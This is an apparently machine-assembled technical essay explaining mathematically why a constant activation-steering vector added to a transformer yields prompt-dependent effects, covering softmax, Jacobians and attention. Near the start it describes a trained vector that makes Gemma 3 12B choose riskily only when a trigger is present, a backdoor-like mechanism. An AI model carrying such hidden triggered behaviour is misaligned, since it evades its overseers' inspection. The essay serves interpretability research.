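# How a constant vector added to a language model produces behaviour that depends on the prompt

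## Why an added vector is a bias term, and what needs explaining

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model processes a prompt, an experimenter adds a fixed vector, the steering vector, to the model's internal state at a chosen layer. One common method for finding the vector, contrastive activation addition, uses pairs of texts, one that shows a behaviour such as flattery and one that doesn't, and averages the difference between the internal states they produce. Another method trains the vector by gradient descent while the model's weights stay frozen.

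The vector's effect depends on the prompt, even though the vector itself is constant. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a vector for Gemma 3 12B that produces risky choices only when the prompt contains a trigger, although they add the vector whether or not the trigger is present. A constant seems unsuited to implementing an if-statement. Whether it is unsuited depends on what the rest of the model computes from the sum of the vector and the activations the prompt produces.

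### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers then revises each vector. Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network called an MLP, and each part adds its output to the vector at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting vector, called the residual stream, as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Anything added to this sum stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

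Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes three linear projections of the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much position i reads from an earlier position j, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at j. A softmax function turns these scores into positive weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one, the attention pattern. The head's output at position i is then

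Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_OV hⱼ

where hⱼ is the residual stream at position j and W_OV is a fixed matrix that combines the value projection with the head's output projection. Queries and keys (the QK circuit) settle where a position reads. The value path (the OV circuit) settles what the head copies from there.

The MLP works on each position separately. In its plain form it multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix; the numbers in the middle are the neurons. Llama, Gemma, Qwen and most other recent models use a gated form, which Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, write as

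W_d ( φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h )

Here ⊙ denotes elementwise multiplication and φ is the nonlinear function. The factor φ(W_g h) is the gate. When a neuron's entry in the gate is near zero, the neuron outputs almost nothing, whatever the value of the other factor.

Before each attention and MLP part, the model normalizes that part's copy of the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard size. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm, used in models such as Llama 2, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and applies a final matrix to produce a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts logits into probabilities,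 so the difference between two tokens' logits equals their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

### Steering as a bias

Write h for the residual stream at one position. Steering replaces it by

h → h + αs

where s is the steering vector and the number α sets its strength. The last step of the preceding MLP is a matrix multiplication, Wu + b, with u the neuron activations and b a bias, a constant that the layer adds whatever its input. (Many models have no such bias, in which case b is zero.) Adding αs straight afterwards gives Wu + (b + αs), which is the same layer with a different bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, set this beside LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small low-rank addition BA to a frozen weight matrix. LoRA changes the layer's output by BAu, which depends on the input u. The steering vector's change does not.

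One can also derive the second kind of change from the first. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) expand the effect of a LoRA adapter to first order in its strength and get an added vector that still depends on the prompt. They then average this vector over a dataset to make it constant, which discards the variation between prompts that a bias cannot express.

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, described their steering vectors as a bias term in the MLP outputs of a layer. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, implemented theirs that way, with one vector per layer. They trained the vectors by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and froze every other parameter. On Qwen2.5-14B, this required training 245 thousand parameters, compared with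 14.7 billion for full training. Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 26.1% to 42.3%, compared with 41.3% for the fully trained model. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors recovered only about 70% of the gain from full training. So a change that is constant at the point where it enters the model can still improve the answers to many different questions.

The equivalence partly depends on where the vector is added. None of the 18 models covered in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) has a bias at the output of a layer or of its MLP, so a steering vector added there corresponds to a bias that the architecture could have had but lacks. Some models do have biases inside attention, but the paper proves that no change to a layer's attention parameters, including these biases, can reproduce a fixed vector at the layer's output, because changing an attention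 bias adds something that differs between inputs. In Gemma 3, the MLP's output is normalized before it is added to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues add their vector before this normalization, so it is a true bias of the MLP, but the normalization rescales it by an amount that varies with the prompt.

The other condition is that the vector is added at every token, as a bias is. Some experiments meet it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a vector added at every position and at every layer except the first two and the last two. *Steering Awareness* (2025), by contrast, adds the vector only at the final token of the prompt, at a single layer about two thirds of the way up. Wang and colleagues add the vector only at the tokens of a codename, such as "City 12345", that stands for a real city.

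A vector placed like this always has the value αs, but it is added only at chosen positions, whereas an ordinary bias is added at every position. In the codename case, those positions depend on the prompt's content. A prompt without the codename gets no vector, so different behaviour on the two kinds of prompt would be unsurprising. The trigger case is harder to explain, because the vector is added at the last token before the model's output whether or not the trigger is present.

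### When the effect can vary

Let x stand for the residual stream at the insertion point on a given prompt, all positions taken together, and let F be everything the model computes from there to the logits. The effect of the vector on that prompt is

D(x) = F(x + αs) − F(x)

with αs added at whichever positions the experimenter chose. Suppose first that F were affine, that is, a fixed matrix plus a constant: F(x) = Ax + c. Then D(x) = A(x + αs) + c − Ax − c = αAs. The prompt cancels, and the vector shifts every logit by the same amount on every prompt.

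For an F that is smooth but not affine, and a small α,

D(x) ≈ J(x) αs

where J(x) is the Jacobian of F at x, the matrix that records how fast each logit changes as each entry of x changes. The vector s is constant and the matrix that multiplies it is not. A one-dimensional example is enough to see how far this can go. Take F(x) = x² and add 0.1. At x = 5 the output rises by 1.01, at x = 1 it rises by 0.21, and at x = −1 it falls by 0.19. The same constant has produced a large effect, a small one and a reversed one.

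For larger α the approximation gives way to an exact formula, in which the Jacobian is averaged along the straight line from x to x + αs:

D(x) = α ∫₀¹ J(x + tαs) s dt

The vector can therefore affect two prompts differently only if J differs between their two lines, which requires F to be nonlinear. *Activation Flow* (2026) uses this fact to construct steering vectors. The added vector is the same for all prompts, but each prompt has its own Jacobian, which the method recomputes as the vector grows.

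A transformer has few kinds of nonlinearity after the insertion point. Attention applies a softmax to its scores and multiplies the resulting pattern by values that the vector may have changed. The MLP has its activation function and, in gated models, the product of gate and input. Adila and colleagues derive the first-order effect of a small shift through a gated MLP, in which the prompt's gate values appear as multipliers. Normalization divides by a quantity that depends on x, so *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) counts the final normalization as part of the Jacobian.

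If the vector enters only a head's values, at every position the head reads, it adds the same constant to the head's output on every prompt, even when the head attends to entirely different tokens. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) derives this by writing the new output as Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_OV (hⱼ + αs). Because the attention weights aᵢⱼ sum to one, this equals the old output plus αW_OV s. The derivation ignores the normalization before attention, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

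The evidence on how much real Jacobians differ between prompts is mixed. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares the Jacobians of single layers on different prompts. The overlap between their dominant directions reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was weaker in between. Small differences in single layers can compound, since F is a composition of many layers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests something closer to F. Across 19 models, steering towards one word changed the log-probabilities of other words. A first-order prediction from averaged Jacobians ranked those changes with a mean correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.04 or less when the words were shuffled. That is good for a linear approximation that ignores the individual prompt, but a correlation over words is weak evidence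 of how much the effect on any one word varies from prompt to prompt.

We can split D(x) into its average over prompts and a prompt-dependent remainder. According to the constant-bias picture, the remainder is small, both in later layers and in the logits. If F were affine, the remainder would be exactly zero. In a real transformer it is not zero, so it is useful to know how large it is for a given vector, strength and set of prompts.

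### Three meanings of "context-dependent"

Researchers call steering context-dependent on the strength of quite different observations, and some of these are compatible with a remainder of zero.

The weakest kind of prompt dependence is a change in probability that differs between prompts. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of "yes" against "no" by 2 on every prompt, and that these are the only likely answers. If the probability of "yes" was 0.5, it rises to 0.88. If it was 0.01, it rises only to 0.07, and if it was 0.99, it hardly changes. All the variation comes from the softmax at the output, which F, as defined above, does not include.

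A change in log-odds that differs between prompts is a stronger finding. If the vector adds 2 to the log-odds on one prompt and 0.5 on another, the logits themselves have moved by different amounts, and the cause must be some nonlinearity before the output softmax. The scale a paper uses therefore matters. Xu and colleagues measure preference as the log-odds between two matched completions and find that it grows roughly in proportion to the strength α while α is small, then bends and flattens. A straight line in α does not show that the effect is the same on every prompt, because each prompt's line can have a different slope.

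The third observation is that the steered behaviour appears on some prompts and is absent or reversed on others. Absence alone proves little, because a constant shift in log-odds can produce it. If a model always outputs its most likely token, and the log-odds for the steered behaviour start at −3 on one prompt and −1 on another, adding 2 to both changes the output on the second prompt but not on the first.

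Reversal is stronger evidence, though it again matters whether we measure probabilities or log-odds. A constant shift in the logits can lower a token's probability on some prompts and raise it on others. For example, if the vector adds 2 to token A and 3 to token B, A becomes less likely where B is its main competitor and more likely where B is a minor one. But a constant shift cannot move the log-odds between the same two tokens up on one prompt and down on another. Reported reversals are too common to attribute to a few odd prompts. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Tan and colleagues in which a contrastive vector moves behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also cites small average effects and low reliability on several datasets.

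### Three accounts

There are three main explanations for why the vector's effect depends on the prompt. In the first, the vector shifts the logits by nearly the same amount on every prompt, but prompts differ in how close they already were to a different output. In the second, the vector changes attention queries or keys, so a position reads from different earlier tokens, and what those tokens carry depends on the prompt. In the third, the vector pushes MLP neurons across their thresholds, and the prompt determines which neurons were already near a threshold. Normalization affects all three because it sets how large the vector is relative to the rest of the residual stream.

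All three can be partly true of the same vector. Since the residual stream is a sum, a vector can pass straight through to the logits and also change an attention pattern and open some gates. The mixture should depend on where the vector is added. A vector added after the last layer passes through only the final normalization and the output matrix, so it can't affect the next token's logits through attention or the MLP. The last-layer vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* are consistent with this. With no steering, adding to each prompt the single token that the vector affected most at the start of the answer reproduced a substantial fraction of the vector's gain in accuracy. For a vector added in an early or middle layer, where most experimenters put it, all three routes are open, and the equations alone don't determine how much each contributes.

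## First view: the shift stays constant and the prompt decides how much it matters

Suppose the vector adds the same amounts to the logits on every prompt. Its effect on what the model writes can still vary a lot, because the softmax turns equal changes in logits into unequal changes in probability, and because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one.

### The same shift at different starting points

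The vector that adds 2 to the log-odds of "yes" against "no" multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.39, on every prompt. On three prompts where "yes" starts with a probability of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99, the vector raises that probability to about 0.07, 0.88 and 0.999. In a hundred sampled answers to each prompt, we should expect about six more "yes" answers on the first, 38 more on the second and at most one more on the third.

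For a small shift δ, the probability p of "yes" changes by about p(1 − p)δ. This change is largest at p = 0.5, so the vector has the most effect on prompts where "yes" and "no" were about equally likely. Under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most likely token, a shift of 2 changes the answer only if the log-odds of "yes" were between −2 and 0 before the shift.

In this view, the prompt sets the starting log-odds of a behaviour and the vector adds a fixed amount to them. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tests a formula of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The prompts contained up to 128 example questions answered in character, for instance as a narcissist, followed by a new question to answer "yes" or "no". In the formula, the examples raise the log-odds of an in-character answer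 by an amount that grows as a power of the number of examples. The steering vector adds an amount that depends on its strength but not on the examples.

They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's probabilities at others. The predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.98, averaged over five personas. The formula also accounts for abrupt changes in behaviour. The same vector has little effect when the prompt contains very few or very many examples, but can switch the model's answer when the number is in between.

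This is good evidence that the effects of context and vector roughly add on the log-odds scale. However, the formula describes a prompt only by how many examples it contains, so a close fit does not show that the vector shifts the log-odds equally on each question.

### A vector that mostly changes the first word

In a real transformer, a vector added after the last layer comes closest to a constant shift in the logits. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* used reinforcement learning to train one such vector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and another for Llama3.1-8B-It, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.

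The last-layer vector raised Qwen's average accuracy over six benchmarks from 14.3% to 29.4%. Full training reached 43.8%, so the vector closed just over half of the gap. In Llama, the vector raised accuracy only from 11.7% to 14.7%, about a fifth of the way to the 26.4% that full training reached. Vectors at most earlier layers did better, but their effects pass through further attention and MLP computation.

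To find out what the Qwen vector does, the researchers multiplied it by the output matrix, leaving out the final normalization, to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The token most closely aligned with the vector was "To". They then measured how the vector changed next-token probabilities at each position of the answers to 1,000 problems. The largest increases were again for "To", mainly at the first generated token.

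The vector acts at every position, and the softmax can explain why its effect is concentrated on the first token. Several openings are plausible at the start of an answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "To" has a probability of 0.2 there. Adding 2 to its log-odds raises this to 0.65. In the middle of an equation, "To" might have a probability of one in a million, and the same shift raises it to about seven in a million. The vector therefore doesn't need to contain any information about where an answer begins.

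To check this, the researchers removed the vector and appended "To" to each prompt. Qwen's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. So most of the apparent improvement in mathematical reasoning came from a different first word. The test does not explain the remaining quarter or show that the vector's other effects on the text are equally simple.

Part of the gap between the original and fully trained models also comes from sampling. With greedy decoding, the original Qwen model scores 24.8%, since it no longer picks unlikely tokens at random. The last-layer vector still raises this to 38.7%, compared with 46.0% for full training, so the vector improves Qwen's score with either decoding method.

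With Llama under greedy decoding, the vector left accuracy essentially unchanged, at 21.6% compared with 21.5% without it. Appending "Step", the token whose probability this vector raised most at the first position, did improve accuracy. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* suggests that the vector didn't help because it also acts after the first token and disturbs later steps of the answer. We should expect this from a constant bias. The softmax makes the shift unimportant at most positions, but at others several tokens may have similar probabilities, and the shift can then push the model towards a worse one.

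### How one token changes the rest of the text

A vector added to the last layer's output can affect the rest of the answer only by changing which token the model writes. Attention at later positions reads the inputs of the layers, and the vector is added too late to change them. If the token changes, the model takes the new token as input and computes the rest of the answer from a different text.

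This gives the prompt a second way to affect the result. Consider only two kinds of opening, "To" and everything else. If the vector raises the probability of "To" on problem x by Δp(x), the expected accuracy on that problem changes by

Δp(x) × [accuracy after "To" − accuracy after other openings]

The bracket differs between problems even if Δp is the same. Suppose the vector raises the probability that the first token is "To" by 0.45 on two problems. On one, the model is right 60% of the time after "To" and 30% of the time otherwise, so its accuracy rises by 13.5 points. On the other, it is right 50% of the time after "To" and 60% otherwise, so its accuracy falls by 4.5 points.

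A constant shift in the logits can therefore have opposite effects on whole answers. This affects how to interpret experiments that judge steering by accuracy, or by asking another model whether a text shows some trait. If steering improves answers to one prompt and worsens answers to another, the difference may come entirely from the text that follows an early change in wording.

The effects of small shifts also accumulate when the vector acts at every generated token. If a word has a probability of 0.001 at each position, and we treat the positions as independent, it appears at least once in about 18% of texts of 200 tokens. Adding 2 to its log-odds raises the probability per position to only 0.0073, but the word now appears in about 77% of such texts. Real positions are not independent, and once the word has appeared it can make related words more likely. A prompt that calls for a long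 answer lets these effects accumulate over more tokens than one that calls for a single word.

### Why most probabilities rise and then fall

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses what happens as the strength of the steering vector grows, using a model simple enough for exact proofs. The model assigns a freely trained vector h to each context c and computes the logits as Wh, where W is a matrix that is fixed after training. Adding the steering vector v with strength α changes the logits to W(h + αv). The shift is αWv in every context, because there is no attention, MLP or normalization between the vector and the output.

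The theory has two main assumptions. The first is that the training data divides into concepts. Each concept is a set of tokens, different concepts share no tokens, and every context contains tokens from only one concept. In the paper's toy vocabulary, the concepts are lower-case, upper-case and Greek letters. Each token has one of two probabilities of coming next, the higher one when the context belongs to its concept. The second assumption is that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed list of tokens.

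They construct v by the contrastive method, from contexts that show the target concept and contexts that don't. Its effect on token z then comes down to one number, M(z). To compute it, average log p(z | c) over the contexts with the concept and subtract the same average over the contexts without it. The steered probability is

p_α(z | c) = p(z | c) e^(αM(z)) / Σ_z′ p(z′ | c) e^(αM(z′))

The shift multiplies each token's original probability by a factor that is the same in every context, and the sum in the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to one. The context affects the new probabilities only through the original ones.

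Differentiating with respect to the strength gives

dp_α(z | c)/dα = p_α(z | c) [M(z) − M̄_α(c)]

where M̄_α(c) is the average of M over next tokens, weighted by their current steered probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its M is above this average. But steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so the average itself keeps rising. (Its rate of increase is the variance of M, which is positive unless all tokens have the same M.) For a token with an intermediate M, the average eventually overtakes it, and from then on its probability falls. Only the tokens with the highest M rise at every strength, and only those with the lowest M always fall. The theorem also shows that tokens outside the target concept peak before those inside it.

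The peak differs between contexts because the average starts from a different value in each. In an example with three tokens, A, B and C, M equals 2, 1 and 0 respectively. The probability of B peaks when the average reaches 1, which happens when A and C have become equally likely. The peak is therefore at α = ½ ln(p_C / p_A), where p_A and p_C are the original probabilities. The table shows the probability of B on three prompts.

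| Original probabilities of A, B, C | B at α = 0 | B at α = 1 | B at α = 2 | B at α = 3 | Strength at which B peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.09, 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 2.25 |
| 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.46 |

At a strength of 1, the vector makes B more likely on the first two prompts and less likely on the third. Yet on all three, the log-odds of B fall by exactly 1 against A and rise by exactly 1 against C. The third prompt already favoured A, so B's probability was past its peak before any steering. No single strength suits all three prompts for producing B, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest adapting the strength to the prompt.

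The total probability of the target concept behaves more simply. It rises with strength in every context, along a roughly S-shaped curve. The cost of steering, measured as the increase in the model's cross-entropy (its average error in predicting the next token), grows for small strengths as

½α² × the average over contexts of the variance of M

There is no term proportional to α because the unsteered model already matches its training data, so a shift in either direction makes its predictions worse. The variance of M again depends on the context. When only one next token is plausible, M has almost no variance, and a small shift barely worsens the predictions. The same shift worsens them more when several tokens with very different values of M are plausible.

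### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then tested these predictions on eleven trained transformers, ranging from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil and medicine. They built each contrastive vector from 500 generated texts that express the concept and 500 other texts.

Adding the vector at a middle or late layer made most of the plotted tokens rise and then fall, while a few kept rising and came to dominate. Vectors added at early layers produced similar curves, but the tokens were less often related to the concept.

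These plots are weaker evidence for a constant shift than they may seem. Each one follows a single prompt and shows only the eight tokens that are most likely at a very large strength. On any one prompt, the softmax makes some token probabilities rise and then fall whenever some logits grow faster than others, even if those rates differ greatly between prompts. Testing whether the shift is constant would require comparing the logit shifts across prompts.

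Another of their results bears more directly on the linear model. In theory, the tokens with the highest M should dominate at large strength. This held for vectors added at the final layer but generally not for those added at intermediate layers. The comparison is imperfect because normalization also affects the results at large strengths, but the pattern fits a linear readout that is accurate near the output and less accurate further from it.

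To measure the probability of a whole concept, the researchers sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were S-shaped, but the results were less regular for early layers and for harder concepts such as lying. Some curves rose early, dipped and rose again. One of these curves came from a small Gemma model steered towards evil, where the judge had counted texts with words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. Stricter instructions removed most of the early rise, so this departure from the theory was largely a measurement error. The prediction about cross-entropy held up best, as steering in either direction increased cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text in all the models.

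### Where a constant shift is not enough

With a linear readout, adding the vector changes the log-odds between tokens z and z′ by the same amount, α[M(z) − M(z′)], on every prompt. If the measured change differs between prompts, neither the softmax nor the feedback through generated text can explain the difference.

The test has to use two fixed tokens, because the change in a group of tokens' log-odds can vary between prompts even when the readout is linear. In the three-token example, if the target concept consists of A and B, a strength of 1 raises the concept's log-odds against C by 1.16 on the first prompt and by 1.73 on the third, where more of the concept's probability was already on A.

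*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures how much the steering vector changes the difference between two answers' logits on each prompt, and counts how often this change has the wrong sign. With the same two answer tokens on every prompt, a linear readout would give the same change each time, so the proportion with the wrong sign could only be zero or one.

Other findings also count against a constant shift, but less decisively. A constant shift in log-odds would keep prompts in their original order, from the least to the most inclined towards a behaviour. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) found almost no relation between the order before and after steering in four models, although its measure of interpretation may not correspond to log-odds. The flattening that Xu and colleagues found at larger strengths would also contradict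 a linear readout if their log-odds compared two single tokens. If they compared completions of several tokens, a linear readout can still produce flattening, because the model applies the softmax once for each token.

The design of the persona experiment gives a clearer argument. In half of the questions that Bigelow and colleagues used, the in-character answer is "yes", and in the other half it is "no". A vector that only added a fixed amount k to the log-odds of "yes" would make in-character answers more likely in one half and less likely in the other. If the examples in the prompt have brought the log-odds of an in-character answer to u, the average probability over the two halves would be

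½[σ(u + k) + σ(u − k)]

where σ is the function that converts log-odds to probabilities. This average equals one half only at u = 0, whatever the value of k. Steering would then leave unchanged the number of examples at which in-character answers become the majority. In the experiment, that number moved with the strength of the vector. Assuming that the reported curves average over both kinds of question, the vector must have raised "yes" on some questions and "no" on others. Its contribution may be constant as a shift towards a persona, but the model still has to use the question to work out which answer that persona would give.

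## Second view: the vector changes which tokens attention reads

A steered model that answers in character, or takes risks only after a trigger, has to use something in the prompt. The steering vector could make it do so by changing which earlier tokens attention reads.

### The effect on one attention head

To keep the algebra simple, we leave out normalization and the encoding of token positions. Adding αs to the input of one attention head at every position then shifts every query by αs_q, every key by αs_k and every value by αs_v, where s_q, s_k and s_v are the head's query, key and value projections of s.

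Without steering, position i gives position j a score of qᵢ · kⱼ / √d′, where d′ is the number of entries in a query or key. With steering, the score becomes

(qᵢ + αs_q) · (kⱼ + αs_k) / √d′ = [qᵢ · kⱼ + α qᵢ · s_k + α s_q · kⱼ + α² s_q · s_k] / √d′

Adding the same number to the scores of all positions j does not change the attention weights that the softmax produces. The terms α qᵢ · s_k and α² s_q · s_k do not involve j, so they cancel. What remains is the original score plus α s_q · kⱼ / √d′, which combines the shift in the query with the original key. The new attention weight is

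ãᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ exp(α s_q · kⱼ / √d′) / Σₗ aᵢₗ exp(α s_q · kₗ / √d′)

Steering multiplies each token's weight, relative to the others, by exp(s_q · kⱼ), where s_q is the steered part of the query and kⱼ is the token's key. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) derives the same four terms and concludes that attention stays the same only if s_q · kⱼ is equal for all the tokens that the head reads.

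This formula has the same form as the one for steered token probabilities in the linear model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. In that model, the exponent M(z) for a vocabulary token is the same in every context. Here the exponent depends on the product of s_q, a constant that the vector supplies, and kⱼ, the key that earlier layers compute from the prompt.

The shift in the values behaves differently. The head's output, before its final projection, is now

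Σⱼ ãᵢⱼ (vⱼ + αs_v) = Σⱼ ãᵢⱼ vⱼ + αs_v

The new weights also sum to one, so the value path still adds the same constant on every prompt.

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, prove a more general version as their Proposition 1. They add a vector q to a head's queries, k to its keys and v to its values, with separate strengths α_q, α_k and α_v. The output at position i becomes

Σⱼ ãᵢⱼ vⱼ + α_v v

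where the new weights satisfy

ãᵢⱼ / ãᵢₗ = (aᵢⱼ / aᵢₗ) exp(α_q q · (kⱼ − kₗ) / √d′)

for any two tokens j and l that position i can read. Neither k nor α_k appears in these formulas, so shifting all the keys by the same vector has no effect. Torop and colleagues also show that steering a head's input with a contrastive vector is equivalent to steering its queries and values together at the same strength.

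A result from video generation agrees with the prediction about keys. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) trained constant vectors to reproduce the improvements that reinforcement learning had made to image and video generators. In the video generator Wan2.1, the video positions read the text prompt in a separate attention step, so all the keys in that step can shift together. Adding a constant only to the input of the keys recovered none of the improvement. The prediction is not exact here, because Wan2.1 normalizes its keys after the shift.

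*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studies models steered to refuse requests and isolates the term that the steering vector adds through each head's values. This term depends on the vector, not on the input. In some heads of Gemma 2 2B, it favoured the same vocabulary tokens whichever method the researchers used to find the vector. So one head can add a constant to the residual stream and also change which tokens it attends to in a way that depends on the prompt.

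### Steering only some positions

The cancellation of the key terms and the constant value shift both require the vector to be present at every position the head reads. Suppose instead that it shifts the keys and values only at a set S of positions, and leaves the query at position i alone. Let m be the total attention that i gives to S before steering and m′ the total afterwards. Meral and colleagues prove that

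m′ / (1 − m′) = [m / (1 − m)] exp(α qᵢ · s_k / √d′)

and that the head's output changes by

(m′ − m)(ō_S − ō_rest) + m′ αs_v

where ō_S and ō_rest are the attention-weighted averages of the original values inside and outside S. The term α qᵢ · s_k, which canceled when every position carried the vector, now moves attention into S or out of it. It contains qᵢ, so the amount depends on the prompt. The value path is no longer constant either, because its shift is proportional to m′. A position that gives 10% of its attention to steered tokens receives a tenth of αs_v, and one that gives them 90% receives nine tenths.

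Meral and colleagues steered SD3.5-M, an image generator in which image tokens and text tokens attend to each other, by adding one set of vectors to the text tokens and another to the image tokens. The vectors were the same for every prompt, yet they recovered 94.4% of the improvement that reinforcement learning had made in drawing the words a prompt asks for. The vectors cannot contain those words, so the model must get them from the prompt. When the researchers replaced the text tokens' keys and values that the image tokens read with those from the unsteered model, only 20.5% of the vectors' gain remained. This shows that most of the effect passes through what image tokens read from text. Because the keys and values were replaced together, it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from a change in the attention weights.

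Experimenters often add the vector only at the last token of the prompt, position t. This position attends to itself as well as to earlier tokens, so the changes to its query, key and value all matter. For two earlier tokens, whose keys are unsteered, the ratio of attention weights changes by the same exponential factor as before. But the score that t gives to itself also gains two terms that no other token's score contains, (α q_t · s_k + α² s_q · s_k) / √d′. These terms change how much t attends to itself compared with the rest of the prompt.

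The value path then contributes only ã_tt αs_v, where ã_tt is the weight that position t gives to itself. If that weight is 5%, the head passes on a twentieth of the value shift, while the change in the query still affects how the position reads every earlier token. Steering at the last token therefore makes a head's effect depend more on the attention weights than steering everywhere does. (The vector also stays in the residual stream at position t, where later layers can use it without attention.)

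Another common choice is to steer every generated token but not the prompt. At first, nearly all the tokens a head attends to are unsteered. As the answer gets longer, steered tokens can receive a larger share of the attention, so the value shift can grow even though the vector stays fixed.

### Rotary position encoding

Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use rotary position encoding. Before computing a score, the model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with some pairs rotating faster than others. The score then depends on the distance between the two tokens and can be written as qᵢᵀ R(j − i) kⱼ / √d′, where R(j − i) is the combined rotation.

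Torop and colleagues leave rotary encoding out of their proofs and state in a footnote that the arguments extend to it "with minor modifications". They do not derive the extension. To do so, we can add the steering vector before the rotation, which is where a vector in the residual stream enters. Apart from the factor 1/√d′, the steered score is

qᵢᵀ R(j − i) kⱼ + α qᵢᵀ R(j − i) s_k + α s_qᵀ R(j − i) kⱼ + α² s_qᵀ R(j − i) s_k

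Every term now contains j, so none of them necessarily cancels in the softmax. The term with s_q and kⱼ still favours tokens with particular keys, but by an amount that also depends on how far back they are. The term with s_q and s_k makes the head attend more at some distances than at others, in the same way on every prompt. The term with qᵢ and s_k does this too, but its effect depends on the current query.

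How much this matters depends on which pairs of numbers s_k falls in. A pair that rotates by 0.001 radians per token turns only 0.2 radians over 200 tokens, so its contribution is similar for all the tokens in that range and mostly cancels. The contribution of a pair that rotates by one radian per token changes sign about every three tokens, so it does not cancel.

In a model with rotary encoding, the exact result for keys holds if the experimenter adds the same vector to all the keys after the rotation, because the extra score is then the same for every j, but it does not hold exactly for vectors added to the residual stream. Rotary encoding does not affect the value path, because the model does not rotate the values.

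For small shifts of any kind, Meral and colleagues give a formula that covers all these cases. If the query at i changes by δqᵢ, and the keys and values at each position j change by δkⱼ and δvⱼ, the head's output oᵢ changes by approximately

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ δvⱼ + (1/√d′) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (vⱼ − oᵢ)(qᵢ · δkⱼ + kⱼ · δqᵢ)

The first sum carries the changes in the values through to the output. The second sum moves the output towards the values of tokens whose scores have risen. With rotary encoding, the queries and keys in this formula are the rotated ones. The formula also applies in later layers, where the shift differs between positions because earlier attention and MLP layers have mixed it with the prompt.

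### Steering the queries alone

Adding a vector only to the queries shows most clearly what a change in attention can do, because the head's own values stay the same. Torop and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For each steered head, they computed a contrastive vector for a behaviour from the queries and added it while the model wrote its answers. GPT-4o then scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 4.

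On Llama, steering the queries raised the score for corrigibility (here, willingness to adopt goals that make the model less helpful, honest or harmless) from 1.94 to 3.29, while steering the values raised it to only 2.93. For power-seeking on Gemma, steering the queries raised the score only from 1.62 to 1.73, while steering the values raised it to 2.57. Changing the attention weights is therefore sometimes enough to change behaviour.

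The results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, suggest one reason. Torop and colleagues used it in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt contains a correct and an incorrect answer. In the open format, the model writes its own answer, and the score is the percentage of answers that are both true and informative.

| Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA | Multiple choice | Open answers |
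|---|---|---|
| No steering | 72.0% | 46.1% |
| Queries steered | 84.4% | 65.8% |
| Values steered | 79.0% | 83.1% |

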